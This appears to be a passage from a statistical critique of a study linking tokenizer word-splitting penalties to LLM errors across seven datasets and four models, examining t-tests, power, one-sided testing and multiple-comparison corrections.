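It does so partly because the 1.72 and 1.87 must come from *waterfall*, unless spaCy mislabelled one of the names, which can't otherwise score more than 1. The maximum then doesn't reflect how *Raysko* and *Praskalo* are split, even though a model would need to recognise those names to answer the question. *Waterfall* is also split sensibly, into *water* and *fall*.

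In the last two rows, Qwen's and Llama's tokenizers split the names in exactly the same way, but the contextual penalty is 0.9999 for Qwen and 0.712 for Llama, so the difference must come from the models' predictions. For Llama to score no more than 0.712 on *Raysko*, the probabilities of *Rays* and *ko* must add up to at least 0.576. *Rays* is a very unlikely way to continue "In which country, is the", so Llama probably gave *ko* a probability of more than one half. This suggests that Llama had learned the name to some extent, even though it placed the waterfall in the wrong country. Qwen gave very low probabilities to all the pieces of at least one of the two names.

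Pawar and colleagues warn that the penalties are not comparable across models or with one another. The anomaly penalty depends on each model's own vectors and is relative to the other tokens in its vocabulary. Phi's anomaly penalty for Helsinki is 0.597 and Mistral's for the waterfall is 0.342, even though Mistral's tokenizer splits more words in the waterfall question and splits *Raysko* into three pieces. The contextual penalty has the same problem as perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts a text. *Uncovering the Fragility of Trustworthy LLMs through Chinese Textual Ambiguity* (2025) notes that perplexity depends on a model's training data, so it is not directly comparable between models or datasets. Researchers therefore have to compare penalties within one model, or rescale them before combining models. Metrics like those in *TokEval* (2026) can compare tokenizers,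 but they evaluate each tokenizer as a whole.

### Splitting or surprise

Linguists measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability given the preceding text. The contextual penalty is similar, but uses 1 − p instead of the logarithm and averages over the pieces. Since split words are mostly rare, the penalty may largely measure how unexpected rare words are. That would be enough to link it to errors. *Adam's Law* (2026) reports that models tend to perform better on more frequent wording, even when the texts compared are not paraphrases of each other.

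Pawar and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They reply that perplexity covers all the tokens in a text, whereas their penalty covers only split words and weights them by part of speech. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal per token, as *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) defines it, so a lower value means better prediction. Pawar and colleagues ran the same one-sided t-test on perplexity as on their penalties. It was significant at the 5% level in 15 settings, compared with 17 for the contextual penalty with the top three. The settings overlap as follows:

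| | Perplexity significant | Perplexity not significant |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual penalty significant | 9 | 8 |
| Contextual penalty not significant | 6 | 5 |

If the two sets of significant settings were unrelated, we would expect them to share about nine settings (17 × 15 / 28), which is what the table shows. The contextual penalty clearly does not just duplicate perplexity. On the question-classification dataset TREC, for example, the penalty is significant for three of the four models, while perplexity is significant for none.

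But the reply doesn't show that the penalty measures splitting. Perplexity averages over every token, including the many common words that a model predicts easily, so a few very surprising words may barely change it. The contextual penalty concentrates on those words. The two measures could therefore give different results even if splitting did no harm and all the errors came from rare words being hard to predict. Four of the eight settings in which only the contextual penalty is significant come from the name-finding dataset, where a sentence with more names gives the model more chances to make a mistake and probably contains more split words.

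A better check would apply the same formula to unsplit words that are as rare as the split ones. If surprise at those words predicted errors equally well, splitting would add nothing to the prediction. *The Impact of Word Splitting* (2024) made a similar comparison, but measured how well models represent the similarity of two words. When word frequency was balanced, splitting still had a negative effect for words with a single meaning and for verbs with several meanings. Splitting may therefore be harmful in itself, but the contextual penalty can't separate that harm from the effect of rarity.

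The plain count of split words is therefore easier to interpret when testing premise 2, as long as the texts are of similar length. It is significant in only 12 settings, but a significant result concerns the number of split words rather than the model's ability to predict them.

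## Comparing the penalties of right and wrong answers

Premise 2 of the causal argument is that wrong answers have higher penalties than right answers, by more than chance would produce. Pawar and colleagues tested this in 28 settings, each pairing one dataset with one model.

### Seven datasets and four models

They chose one dataset for each of seven tasks:

| Dataset | Task | Items | Accuracy of the four models |
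|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | Say what type of answer a question needs | 500 | 71.0–79.6% |
| RTE | Decide whether one text follows from another | 2,490 | 74.8–89.5% |
| boolq | Answer a yes/no question about a passage | 3,200 | 75.5–79.8% |
| Geography | Answer a factual question from memory | 2,879 | 69.9–79.0% |
| CoNLL | Find the people, organisations and places in a sentence | 1,525 | 28.0–48.1% |
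| GSM | Solve a school maths problem | 1,319 | 64.0–91.6% |
| MBPP | Write a short Python program | 427 | 37.2–59.5% |

The models were Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion parameters), Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B. Limited hardware ruled out larger models. All four date from 2024 and are far weaker than today's leading models, which may handle split words better.

The temperature was 0 throughout. The prompts contained instructions but no worked examples, except on CoNLL, where they included eight. Pawar and colleagues also removed CoNLL sentences that had no verb or fewer than five words.

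The penalties of right and wrong answers were compared in each of 28 settings using twelve measures: the two baselines and ten combinations of a penalty with a way of adding it up over the text. With 336 comparisons in total, a fair number of false positives could occur by chance.

### The two tests on ten invented items

Pawar and colleagues used Student's t-test, which compares the gap between two averages with the spread inside the groups. William Gosset, a chemist at the Guinness brewery, proposed it in 1908 and published under the name "Student" because he could not use his own, as *Operating with Data* recounts. With n_w wrong and n_r right answers,

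t = ( mean penalty of wrong answers − mean penalty of right answers ) / ( s × √(1/n_w + 1/n_r) ),

where s is the standard deviation of the penalties within the groups. The denominator is the standard error of the gap.

Suppose a model gets four items wrong, with penalties of 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, and six items right, with penalties of 0, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 1.1 and 1.3. The means are 1.1 and 0.7, so the gap is 0.4. The squared distances of the penalties from their own group's mean add up to 0.20 for the wrong answers and 1.06 for the right ones. Dividing the total of 1.26 by 8 (the number of items minus the number of groups) gives 0.1575, and s is the square root of that, 0.397. The standard error is then 0.397 × √(1/4 + 1/6) = 0.256, and t is 0.4 / 0.256 = 1.56.

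With ten items, t must exceed 1.86 for a one-sided p-value below 0.05, and here the p-value is 0.079. The gap is large, at a full standard deviation, but ten items are too few to rule out chance.

The Mann–Whitney test uses only the order of the penalties. It pairs every wrong answer with every right answer and counts the pairs in which the wrong answer has the higher penalty. In the example, there are 19 such pairs out of 24. If penalties were unrelated to correctness, any four of the ten items would be equally likely to be the wrong ones. There are 210 ways to choose four items, and 18 of them give a count of 19 or more, so the p-value is 18/210, or 0.086.

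Pawar and colleagues added the Mann–Whitney test because the t-test assumes that penalties follow a normal distribution. That assumption matters little in samples of this size. In *t-tests, non-parametric tests, and large studies*, Fagerland (2012) simulated two strongly skewed groups of 1,000 values with equal means and medians but standard deviations 10% apart. The t-test was significant in 5% of the runs, the expected rate for equal means. The Mann–Whitney test was significant in 99%, because a random value from one group was slightly more likely to exceed a random value from the other. Fagerland recommends the t-test for comparing means in large studies.

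The two tests can also disagree widely on real penalties. For Mistral on Geography, the maximum under-trained penalty has a p-value of 0.017 by the t-test and 0.725 by the Mann–Whitney test. This may be because texts without split words have a penalty of exactly 0, far below the other values. A few extra zeros among the right answers would lower their mean penalty considerably but barely change the ranking.

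A more serious problem is that Student's t-test assumes an equal spread in both groups. Fagerland's simulation used Welch's version, which doesn't assume this, and *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) also treats Welch's version as the suitable default. The difference matters when one group is much smaller, and here there are usually far fewer wrong answers than right ones. Phi got 336 RTE items wrong and 2,154 right. If the standard deviation of the penalties were 20% larger for the wrong answers, Student's test would give a false positive about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

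### Results by dataset and model

The contextual penalty, averaged over the three worst words, is significant at the 5% level in 17 of the 28 settings by the t-test and in 18 by the Mann–Whitney test. The tests agree in 25 settings.

| Dataset | Models with a significant result, t-test | Models with a significant result, Mann–Whitney |
|---|---|---|
| TREC | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| RTE | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
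| boolq | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Geography | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| CoNLL | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| GSM | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| MBPP | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

Pawar and colleagues leave the weak results on RTE and GSM for future work. They also suggest that splitting affects more datasets when a model has a smaller vocabulary. By the t-test, the penalty is significant on six datasets for Phi and five for Mistral, whose vocabularies have about 32,000 tokens. It is significant on four for Qwen, with 152,000 tokens, and two for Llama, with 128,000. Llama doesn't fit the pattern on this test, since it has fewer significant results than Qwen despite its smaller vocabulary. The Mann–Whitney test reverses their order, with three datasets for Qwen and four for Llama. The four models also differ in size, training data and skill, so comparing them gives only weak evidence about the effect of vocabulary size.

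Pawar and colleagues also ranked each dataset's items by the same penalty and compared Phi's accuracy on the highest and lowest tenths. They report a difference on all seven datasets, including RTE and GSM. This comparison is easier to picture than a gap between mean penalties, but it uses only a fifth of the items. A tenth of MBPP is about 43 programs, and at Phi's accuracy, the 95% confidence interval for a difference between two groups of that size extends about 21 percentage points either way. For TREC, it extends about 16 points. They call the differences significant but give no test or interval for them. Ties may also be a problem, because if more than a tenth of a dataset's texts have no split word, those texts all have a penalty of 0 and the choice of which go in the lowest tenth is arbitrary.

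### What a one-sided test hides

Pawar and colleagues expected wrong answers to have higher penalties, so they made both tests one-sided. A one-sided test can't give a significant result in the other direction, however large the difference. According to *Failing the Future*, a replication study in psychology, the one-sided p-value is 1 minus half the two-sided p-value when the difference is in the opposite direction to the prediction. A one-sided p-value of 0.999 therefore corresponds to a two-sided p-value of 0.002.

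Right answers had significantly more split words than wrong ones in three settings, which were Llama on RTE, Llama on Geography (one-sided p = 0.998, two-sided p = 0.004), and Mistral on RTE (one-sided p = 0.987, two-sided p = 0.026). With one-sided tests, 12 of the 28 settings are significant for this measure, and the other 16 look like mere failures to find an effect. With two-sided tests, 10 settings support the hypothesis, 3 contradict it, and 15 are undecided.

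Longer texts might explain the reversal for Llama on RTE, where the right answers also had more tokens, but probably not the reversal on Geography, where Llama's right and wrong answers had nearly the same number of tokens. The other three models show the expected pattern on the same 2,879 questions, with p-values of 0.015 or less.

The contextual penalty with the three worst words has no significant reversals, but its results depend on using a one-sided test. With two-sided tests, the number of significant settings falls from 17 to 11, and none of the three on TREC is still significant.

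Whether the one-sided test was justified depends on the standard applied. *Determining the power of a 1-sided z-test* argues that a two-sided test makes little sense when theory is strong enough to predict the direction. *Hypothesis testing, type I and type II errors* is stricter and accepts one-sided tests when only one direction matters. Its example is testing whether a drug has more side effects than a placebo, since there is no need to test whether it has fewer.

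Split words don't meet the stricter condition. A reversal would be evidence against premise 2, and could mean that splitting sometimes helps or that texts with more split words are easier. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) found a similar reversal when testing how well models count the items in a list. Every model did better on random strings than on the comparison items, by 7 to 24 percentage points, although the strings had about four times as many tokens. The strings were also more distinctive, which may have made them easier to count.

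### What each setting could detect

A result can also fail to reach significance because the dataset is too small. Power is the probability that a test gives a significant result when there is a real effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, and the minimum detectable effect is the smallest effect for which the test has that much power.

For a one-sided t-test at the 5% level, it is

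smallest detectable gap = 2.49 × √(1/n_w + 1/n_r),

in standard deviations of the penalty. The square root is the standard error of the gap in the same units. To be significant, an estimated gap has to exceed 1.645 standard errors. Estimates vary around the true gap, and 80% of them are above a point 0.842 standard errors below it. A true gap of 1.645 + 0.842, or about 2.49 standard errors, therefore gives a significant result 80% of the time.

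For Phi on RTE, with 336 wrong and 2,154 right answers, the smallest detectable gap is 0.15 standard deviations. For Qwen on MBPP, with 173 wrong and 254 right, it is 0.25. Across all 28 settings, it ranges from 0.10 on boolq and Geography to 0.28 for Phi on TREC. High accuracy can make small gaps harder to detect because it leaves few wrong answers to compare. GSM has three times as many items as MBPP, but Qwen got only 111 of them wrong, so its smallest detectable gap is also 0.25.

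Pawar and colleagues report p-values but no mean penalties. A reader can still estimate the gap from the p-value, which gives its size in standard errors. For Llama on boolq, the contextual penalty has a p-value of 0.012, which implies a gap of 0.099 standard deviations. For Qwen on MBPP, the p-value is 0.150 and the gap is 0.102. The gaps are nearly equal, but only the one on boolq counts towards the 17. If the true gap were 0.10 in both settings, the test would detect it 73% of the time on boolq and 26% on MBPP.

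The number of significant settings therefore depends on both the size of the effect and the size of the dataset. The implied gaps on TREC are between 0.15 and 0.20 for the four models. On boolq they are only about 0.09 to 0.10 for every model but Phi, yet boolq has four significant settings and TREC has three. On RTE, the smallest detectable gaps are between 0.11 and 0.16, so gaps as large as those on TREC would probably have been detected in most of its settings.

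Low power also distorts significant results. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) found that underpowered experiments are common in language processing, and warns that their significant findings tend to exaggerate the true effect or get its direction wrong. For Qwen on MBPP, an estimated gap must be at least 0.16 to be significant, so a true gap of 0.10 can be detected only if the estimate is at least 60% too high.

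Detecting a gap of 0.10 with 80% power would take about 2,600 programming problems instead of 427. Asking the same questions again would not be a substitute, because at temperature 0 a model gives practically the same answer every time. When answers do vary, repeated sampling can help. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) discusses an example from Miller in which sampling more answers to each question reduced the minimum detectable effect from 13.2% to 7.5%.

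### From penalties to accuracy

The t-test compares penalties after sorting the items by answer. Someone who wants to know how much splitting matters would rather have the reverse, the change in accuracy as the penalty rises. A regression of correctness on the penalty gives this directly. In a linear regression, when the gap is small,

change in accuracy per standard deviation of penalty ≈ −a(1 − a) × gap,

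where a is the model's accuracy and the gap is in standard deviations, as before. For Llama on boolq this is 0.798 × 0.202 × 0.099, or a loss of 1.6 percentage points. For Qwen on MBPP it is 0.595 × 0.405 × 0.102, or 2.5 points. The same gap in penalties thus corresponds to a larger loss of accuracy on MBPP, because right and wrong answers are more evenly balanced there.

The regression gives the same p-value as Student's t-test, since both test whether the penalty and correctness are correlated. But the regression gives its result in units people care about, and it can include other properties of the text, such as length.

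In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did both kinds of analysis on texts with added typos, which also break words into more tokens. They took 4,160 cases that a model answered correctly without typos and used logistic regression to predict which answers would become wrong. An increase of one standard deviation in fragmentation multiplied the odds of a wrong answer by 1.93, which would raise a 20% chance of error to about 33%. With the change in the number of tokens held fixed, the factor was 2.84, which would raise the same 20% chance to about 42%. When they instead grouped the cases by outcome, those that became wrong had gained more tokens. This comparison agrees with the regression but doesn't show how many errors to expect from a given amount of fragmentation.

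These figures are much larger than those for ordinary text, but they don't isolate the effect of splitting. The regression combines texts with typos in 5% to 30% of their words, so texts with higher fragmentation scores also have more misspelled words. In a separate experiment, Zhu and colleagues tested two kinds of typo on 500 maths problems. Llama 3.1's accuracy was 69.4% on clean text, 68.2% when they swapped adjacent letters, and 64.2% when they replaced letters with characters from neighbouring keys. The two kinds of typo fragmented the text almost equally, so the amount of fragmentation can't explain the difference in accuracy between them.

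### Not significant and negligible

The eleven settings without a significant t-test don't all support the same conclusion. Tomek and colleagues recommend equivalence testing to distinguish a negligible effect from one that the data can't reliably detect. The researcher first sets a margin, the largest effect in either direction that would still be too small to matter. Two one-sided tests then check whether the true effect could be above the margin's upper limit or below its lower limit. If the tests reject both possibilities, the effect is negligible by that standard. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin.

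Suppose a researcher had decided in advance to ignore any change smaller than 3 percentage points of accuracy per standard deviation of penalty. Working back from the printed p-values gives these approximate results for three settings:

| Setting | One-sided p-value | Change in accuracy (points) | 90% interval | Verdict with a margin of 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi on RTE | 0.242 | −0.5 | −1.6 to +0.6 | Not significant, negligible |
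| Llama on boolq | 0.012 | −1.6 | −2.8 to −0.4 | Significant, negligible |
| Qwen on MBPP | 0.150 | −2.5 | −6.4 to +1.4 | Not significant, undecided |

Phi's result on RTE rules out a change of more than 1.6 points in either direction. Qwen's result on MBPP rules out very little, since it is compatible with a loss of 6.4 points, which would be the largest effect in the table. Llama's effect on boolq is statistically significant but falls within the margin.

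The verdicts depend on the margin. With a margin of 1 point, none of the three effects would count as negligible. Tomek and colleagues suggest basing the margin on considerations such as the smallest difference that would still support the theory, and they accept that researchers will choose differently. Few people state a margin. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original and found none with a numerical margin set in advance. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) avoids the choice by reporting the tightest margin that the data support. For the three settings above, that margin would be 1.6, 2.8 and 6.4 points.

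Some recent papers distinguish between failing to detect an effect and showing that there is none. *Does Morphological Correctness Matter for Tokenization?* (2026) compared tokenizers that split Tagalog words at their real grammatical boundaries with a control that used scrambled ones, and found no reliable advantage for the real boundaries. It calls this "an absence of detection rather than equivalence", because the study had not set an equivalence margin. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026) reports an observed effect of 0.009, when the smallest detectable effect was about 0.033, and concludes that the data can't distinguish a small effect from none.

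### A correlation and a weak cause

Pawar and colleagues conclude that they established the statistical significance of their hypothesis on seven tasks and four models. This wording is too strong for RTE, where no model had a significant result. It also doesn't distinguish their general hypothesis, that splitting words harms performance, from the one they tested, that wrong answers have a higher average penalty than right ones.

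They are more cautious in their limitations section, where they claim only a correlation. They call bad tokenization a weak cause because models also make mistakes on texts with no penalty. They also note that they tested few models and only one dataset per task. They could not include closed models such as OpenAI's, because the penalties require access to a model's token vectors or its probabilities for the input text.

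The contextual penalty correlates weakly with whether an answer is right, accounting for about 0.2% of the variation for Llama on boolq. This doesn't establish that splitting words has only a small effect on correctness, or any effect at all. The correlation could understate the harm if the penalty measures splitting poorly or if texts with more split words are easier in other ways.

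## Chance findings across many models, tasks and measures

If the contextual penalty had nothing to do with right and wrong answers, each of the 28 tests would still have a 5% chance of a significant result. Pawar and colleagues report their p-values without adjusting for the number of tests. Premise 2, that wrong answers have higher penalties by more than chance would produce, therefore depends on how many of the 17 significant settings survive an adjustment. These are the t-test p-values for the contextual penalty, averaged over the three worst words:

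| Dataset | Phi | Mistral | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 0.043 | 0.028 | 0.033 | 0.069 |
| RTE | 0.242 | 0.459 | 0.574 | 0.469 |
| boolq | 0.000 | 0.012 | 0.018 | 0.012 |
| Geography | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.078 |
| CoNLL | 0.012 | 0.000 | 0.030 | 0.011 |
| GSM | 0.040 | 0.265 | 0.230 | 0.116 |
| MBPP | 0.002 | 0.037 | 0.150 | 0.061 |

The p-values are rounded to three decimals, so 0.000 means anything below 0.0005. If there were no real effects, we would expect about 1.4 of the 28 settings (28 × 0.05) to be significant by chance. Seventeen is far more than that, but we can't tell from the count which of the 17 effects are real.

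### Avoiding even one false positive

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests. For 28 independent tests at the 0.05 significance level, with no real effects, it is 1 − 0.95²⁸, or 76%. The Bonferroni correction keeps it to at most 5% by dividing the significance level by the number of tests, so a p-value must be at most 0.05/28, or 0.0018, to count as significant. This works even if the tests are dependent, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never larger than the sum of their probabilities. However, the correction reduces power, making real effects harder to detect.

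The procedure in Holm (1979), *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, recovers some of that power. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/28, the next with 0.05/27, and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its limit and counts only the earlier results as significant.

To see why this is safe, suppose that 20 of the 28 null hypotheses are true. At most eight p-values from real effects can come before the first one from a true null hypothesis, so the limit at that point is 0.05/20 or lower. The procedure can therefore produce a false positive only if at least one of the 20 p-values from true null hypotheses is 0.05/20 or less, and the probability of that is at most 5%. In an example with ten tests, Holm calculated that the probability of detecting both of two moderate effects rose from 0.439 with the Bonferroni correction to 0.565 with his procedure.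 Since his procedure never detects less than the Bonferroni correction, he argued that it should replace that correction wherever researchers test hypotheses.

The five p-values printed as 0.000 in the table pass Holm's procedure. They belong to Phi, Mistral and Qwen on Geography, Phi on boolq, and Mistral on CoNLL. The sixth smallest, for Phi on MBPP, is printed as 0.002, and its limit is 0.05/23, or 0.00217. The unrounded value could be anywhere from 0.0015 to 0.0025, so it may or may not pass. The next value, 0.011, is well above its limit. Five or six of the 17 settings therefore remain significant, and none of them involves Llama.

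Even five are enough to reject the idea that chance produced the whole pattern. The evidence is too weak by this standard to support a claim about one particular setting, such as Llama on boolq.

### Accepting a share of false positives

Many conclusions don't depend on every result being right. In *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) give the example of a new treatment compared with an old one on many outcomes. The new treatment may well be better overall even if one of its apparent benefits is a false positive. They proposed controlling the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant, rather than the chance of any false positive.

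Their procedure also sorts the p-values. It looks for the highest rank i at which

p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ (i / number of tests) × 0.05,

where p₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest p-value, and declares that result and all those with smaller p-values significant. The limits rise much faster than Holm's. Benjamini and Hochberg applied both kinds of correction to a trial of clot-dissolving drugs, which had compared two treatments on 15 outcomes and reported lower mortality with a p-value of 0.0095. That was the fourth smallest of the 15. The Bonferroni limit was 0.0033, so the mortality result failed, but it passed the new limit of 0.013.

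For the contextual penalty, the eleventh smallest p-value is 0.018, below its limit of 0.0196. The twelfth is 0.028, above its limit of 0.0214, and none of the later ones pass. So 11 of the 17 significant settings remain significant, and rounding does not change that count. The six that lose significance are all three results on TREC, plus Phi on GSM, Qwen on CoNLL and Mistral on MBPP. Those that remain are all four models on boolq, three on Geography, three on CoNLL, and Phi on MBPP.

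The result also depends on the test. The same correction reduces the number of significant settings from 18 to 14 with the Mann–Whitney test, and from 11 to 6 with two-sided t-tests.

The choice between the two error rates should depend on the claim. Premise 2 is about a general tendency, which one false positive among eleven would not overturn, so the false discovery rate seems the better fit. In *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, Demšar (2006) considered it less suitable for evaluating learning algorithms because researchers must decide what rate is acceptable, but they make a similar decision when they choose a significance level. The 5% is an average over many repetitions of the study, so more than 5% of these particular eleven results could be false.

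### Four models, one set of questions

On boolq, all four models have a significant result. This looks like one finding and three replications, but the models answered the same 3,200 questions. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, describes a model's score on a question as

score = overall mean + model effect + question effect + noise,

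where the question effect is the same for every model. Suppose that, by chance, the hard questions drawn for a dataset contain more split words than hard questions usually do. All the models will tend to get those questions wrong. Their tokenizers also tend to split the same rare words, so all four t-tests may show a gap that would not appear in another draw of questions.

Four independent tests would all give false positives one time in 160,000 (0.05⁴). If the four models gave identical answers, they would all do so one time in 20. The actual probability lies between these extremes and can't be determined from the p-values alone. Testing on new questions would provide much better evidence of replication than testing another model on the old ones.

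Mandujano Reyes studied a related problem by simulating four equally good models that answered the same 400 questions, then comparing all six pairs. Without correction, at least one comparison was significant in 19.2% of 2,000 runs. The Bonferroni correction reduced this to 4.2%. Analysis of variance, which tests in one step whether the models differ at all, was significant in 5.2% of runs.

Six independent tests would have had a 26.5% chance of producing at least one false positive, so sharing questions lowered that chance. It didn't lower the average number of false positives, which is 6 × 0.05, or 0.3 per run, in both cases. Runs with any false positives must therefore have had more of them, about 1.6 on average instead of 1.1, and several false positives together are easy to mistake for replications.

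The correction also changed the results of a real comparison. Mandujano Reyes compared six small models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge and reasoning benchmark. Five of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly before correction, and three did afterwards.

Benjamini and Hochberg proved their result for independent tests, and the tests in the eleven settings may also be dependent. In *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency*, Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001) proved that the procedure still works under certain kinds of positive dependence. Their proof covers one-sided tests with normally distributed test statistics, as long as no statistic for a true null hypothesis is negatively correlated with another statistic. The tests here probably fit that case, because shared questions should push the results of different models in the same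 direction, and results on different datasets should be unrelated.

For any other kind of dependence, Benjamini and Yekutieli provide a stricter version that divides the 5% by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/28, or 3.93. It leaves six settings, and Holm's procedure supports the same five or six. Unlike the count of six, the count of eleven relies on a plausible assumption about how the tests are related.

### On how many datasets does the effect appear?

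Premise 4 is that the gap appears across models and tasks. Counting the datasets on which each model shows a significant gap can give a number that is too high or too low. Demšar found that researchers often compared two algorithms this way in papers at a leading machine learning conference between 1999 and 2003, counting the datasets on which one was significantly better. In his hypothetical example, one algorithm beats another on all of 1,000 datasets, but never significantly. The count would be zero, although luck could hardly explain that many wins. He recommended comparing two algorithms across datasets with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the direction and relative size of every difference.

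Llama's results are a smaller example of the same pattern. Only two of the seven datasets give a significant result, but Llama's wrong answers have the higher average penalty on all seven. If each direction were equally likely, the chance of all seven going this way would be 1 in 128.

Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017), in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, propose a count with a statistical guarantee. Their method uses partial conjunction tests, which were developed by Benjamini and Heller. For each number u, the null hypothesis is that the effect is real on fewer than u of the N datasets. If so, at least N − u + 1 datasets have no effect. The method sets aside the u − 1 smallest p-values, since these could all come from real effects, and tests whether the rest could be due to chance. There are two ways to combine the remaining p-values:

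Bonferroni: p = (N − u + 1) × p₍ᵤ₎

Fisher: p = P( χ² ≥ −2 × [ ln p₍ᵤ₎ + … + ln p₍ₙ₎ ] ), with n = N.

Here χ² is a chi-squared variable with 2(N − u + 1) degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of the sum if the tests are independent and there are no effects. The method starts at u = 1 and raises u until the combined p-value exceeds 0.05. The count is the last u with a combined p-value of at most 0.05. The probability that this count exceeds the true number of datasets with an effect is at most 5%.

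Llama's p-values, from smallest to largest, are 0.011, 0.012, 0.061, 0.069, 0.078, 0.116 and 0.469. The Bonferroni version fails at u = 1, because 7 × 0.011 is 0.077, so its count is 0. The Fisher version passes for u = 1, 2 and 3. For u = 4, it combines the four largest p-values. The sum of their logarithms, multiplied by −2, is 16.27, which gives a combined p-value of 0.039, so it passes again. It fails for u = 5, where the combined p-value is 0.091, so its count is 4.

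The same calculation for each model gives:

| Model | Vocabulary | Significant datasets, uncorrected | Bonferroni count | Fisher count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi | about 32,000 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Mistral | about 32,000 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Qwen | 152,000 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Llama | 128,000 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

The Bonferroni version uses one p-value at a time, so at least one must be very small. The Fisher version combines the evidence from all of them. Four of Llama's p-values lie between 0.06 and 0.12. None is significant on its own, but so many low values would be unusual by chance. Dror and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared two programs for analysing sentence structure on seven types of text. The better program was significantly better on two types, the Bonferroni count was 1, and the Fisher count was 5.

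The Fisher version is valid only for independent tests. Dror and colleagues treat datasets as independent if they share no samples and neither is a transformation of the other. The seven datasets here appear to meet this condition, so the Fisher count is suitable for a single model across these datasets, but not for four models on one dataset. In a simulation with 100 tests and no real effects, the Fisher version detected an effect in 2.1% of runs when the tests were independent. When two thirds of the tests belonged to correlated groups, it did so in 23.4% of runs, compared with 4.6% for the Bonferroni version.

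To combine the models as well, one can multiply each dataset's smallest p-value by four. This tests whether at least one model shows the effect on that dataset, and it remains valid even though the models share questions. The results are below 0.002 for boolq, Geography and CoNLL, about 0.008 for MBPP, 0.112 for TREC, 0.16 for GSM and 0.97 for RTE. Both versions of the count then support an effect on at least four of the seven datasets. The effect is significant on boolq, Geography, CoNLL and MBPP under Holm's procedure.

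This supports premise 4 better than the figure of 17 settings does. The gap appears on more than half of the datasets, but in more models on some than on others. Applying the Bonferroni version to the four models within each dataset supports an effect in all four models on boolq and CoNLL, in three on Geography and in only one on MBPP. It supports none on TREC, where three models had significant results before correction. Those three p-values are between 0.028 and 0.043, and the smallest would have to be below 0.0125 to establish an effect in even one model.

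### Do small vocabularies suffer on more datasets?

Pawar and colleagues suggest that splitting affects more datasets when a model's vocabulary is small, and the corrected counts give this mixed support. The Bonferroni counts rank the four models in the same order as the uncorrected counts. But Llama ties with Mistral on the Fisher counts, even though Llama's vocabulary is four times as large.

Both corrected counts are lower bounds on the number of datasets with an effect, so the true number could be higher. Llama's Bonferroni count of 0 means this method can't establish an effect on any dataset, but there could still be an effect on all seven.

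The uncorrected counts of significant results also can't show whether splitting affects Phi more than Llama, because similar p-values can fall on opposite sides of the threshold. On TREC, for example, Phi's result counts as significant (p = 0.043) but Llama's does not (p = 0.069). Phi has the smaller p-value on six of the seven datasets, which could mean that splitting affects it more. Testing this would require estimating the size of the effect for each model and testing the difference between the estimates.

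Even a clear difference between these models would be weak evidence about vocabularies in general. If vocabulary size had no effect and the order of the four models were random, the two with small vocabularies would still take the top two places one time in six.

### The best of twelve measures

The 17 significant settings come from one of twelve measures that Pawar and colleagues tested on the same answers. Two versions of the contextual penalty were significant in 17 settings, and the other ten measures were significant in 10 to 14. Pawar and colleagues call the contextual penalty the best measure because of this count.

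The highest of several counts tends to be too high, because chance has usually raised it. If all twelve measures were useless and gave independent results, each would have 1.4 significant settings on average, but the best would have about 3.5. The real measures overlap heavily, so the effect should be smaller here. Choosing the highest count therefore can't explain a count of 17, but it could explain part of the lead over the other measures.

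That lead also depends on not correcting for multiple tests. Applying each procedure to the 28 p-values of six of the measures gives these numbers of significant settings:

| Measure | Uncorrected | Benjamini-Hochberg | Holm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| Number of split words | 12 | 10 | 9 |
| Anomaly penalty, maximum | 13 | 13 | 9 |
| Contextual penalty, sum | 14 | 12 | 8 |
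| Contextual penalty, maximum | 17 | 13 | 9 |
| Contextual penalty, top three | 17 | 11 | 5 or 6 |

After the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, the contextual penalty with the three worst words is significant in fewer settings than the plain number of tokens. With Holm's procedure, it has the fewest significant settings of all the measures. Many of its p-values were just below 0.05, whereas those of the simple counts were more often very small or not significant. Without the doubled weights, the penalty with the three worst words is significant in eight settings instead of eleven after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

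Researchers should also correct for tests that they ran but didn't emphasise. In the paper on *evalci*, a software library for comparing models, Chandrahas (2026) does this for a ranking of nine models on the MMLU knowledge test. The ranking has eight gaps between neighbouring models but implies comparisons between all 36 pairs. After correction for 36 tests with Holm's procedure, three of the eight gaps were not significant.

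The equivalent correction for the contextual penalty covers all 336 tests. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure then leaves the same eleven settings, unless one of their p-values was just above the cut-off before rounding. The cut-off depends on how many p-values are small, and because 152 of the 336 are below 0.05, it stays between 0.018 and 0.019. Holm's procedure would start with a cut-off of 0.05/336, or about 0.00015, but the p-values are printed to only three decimals, which is too few to show which results pass.

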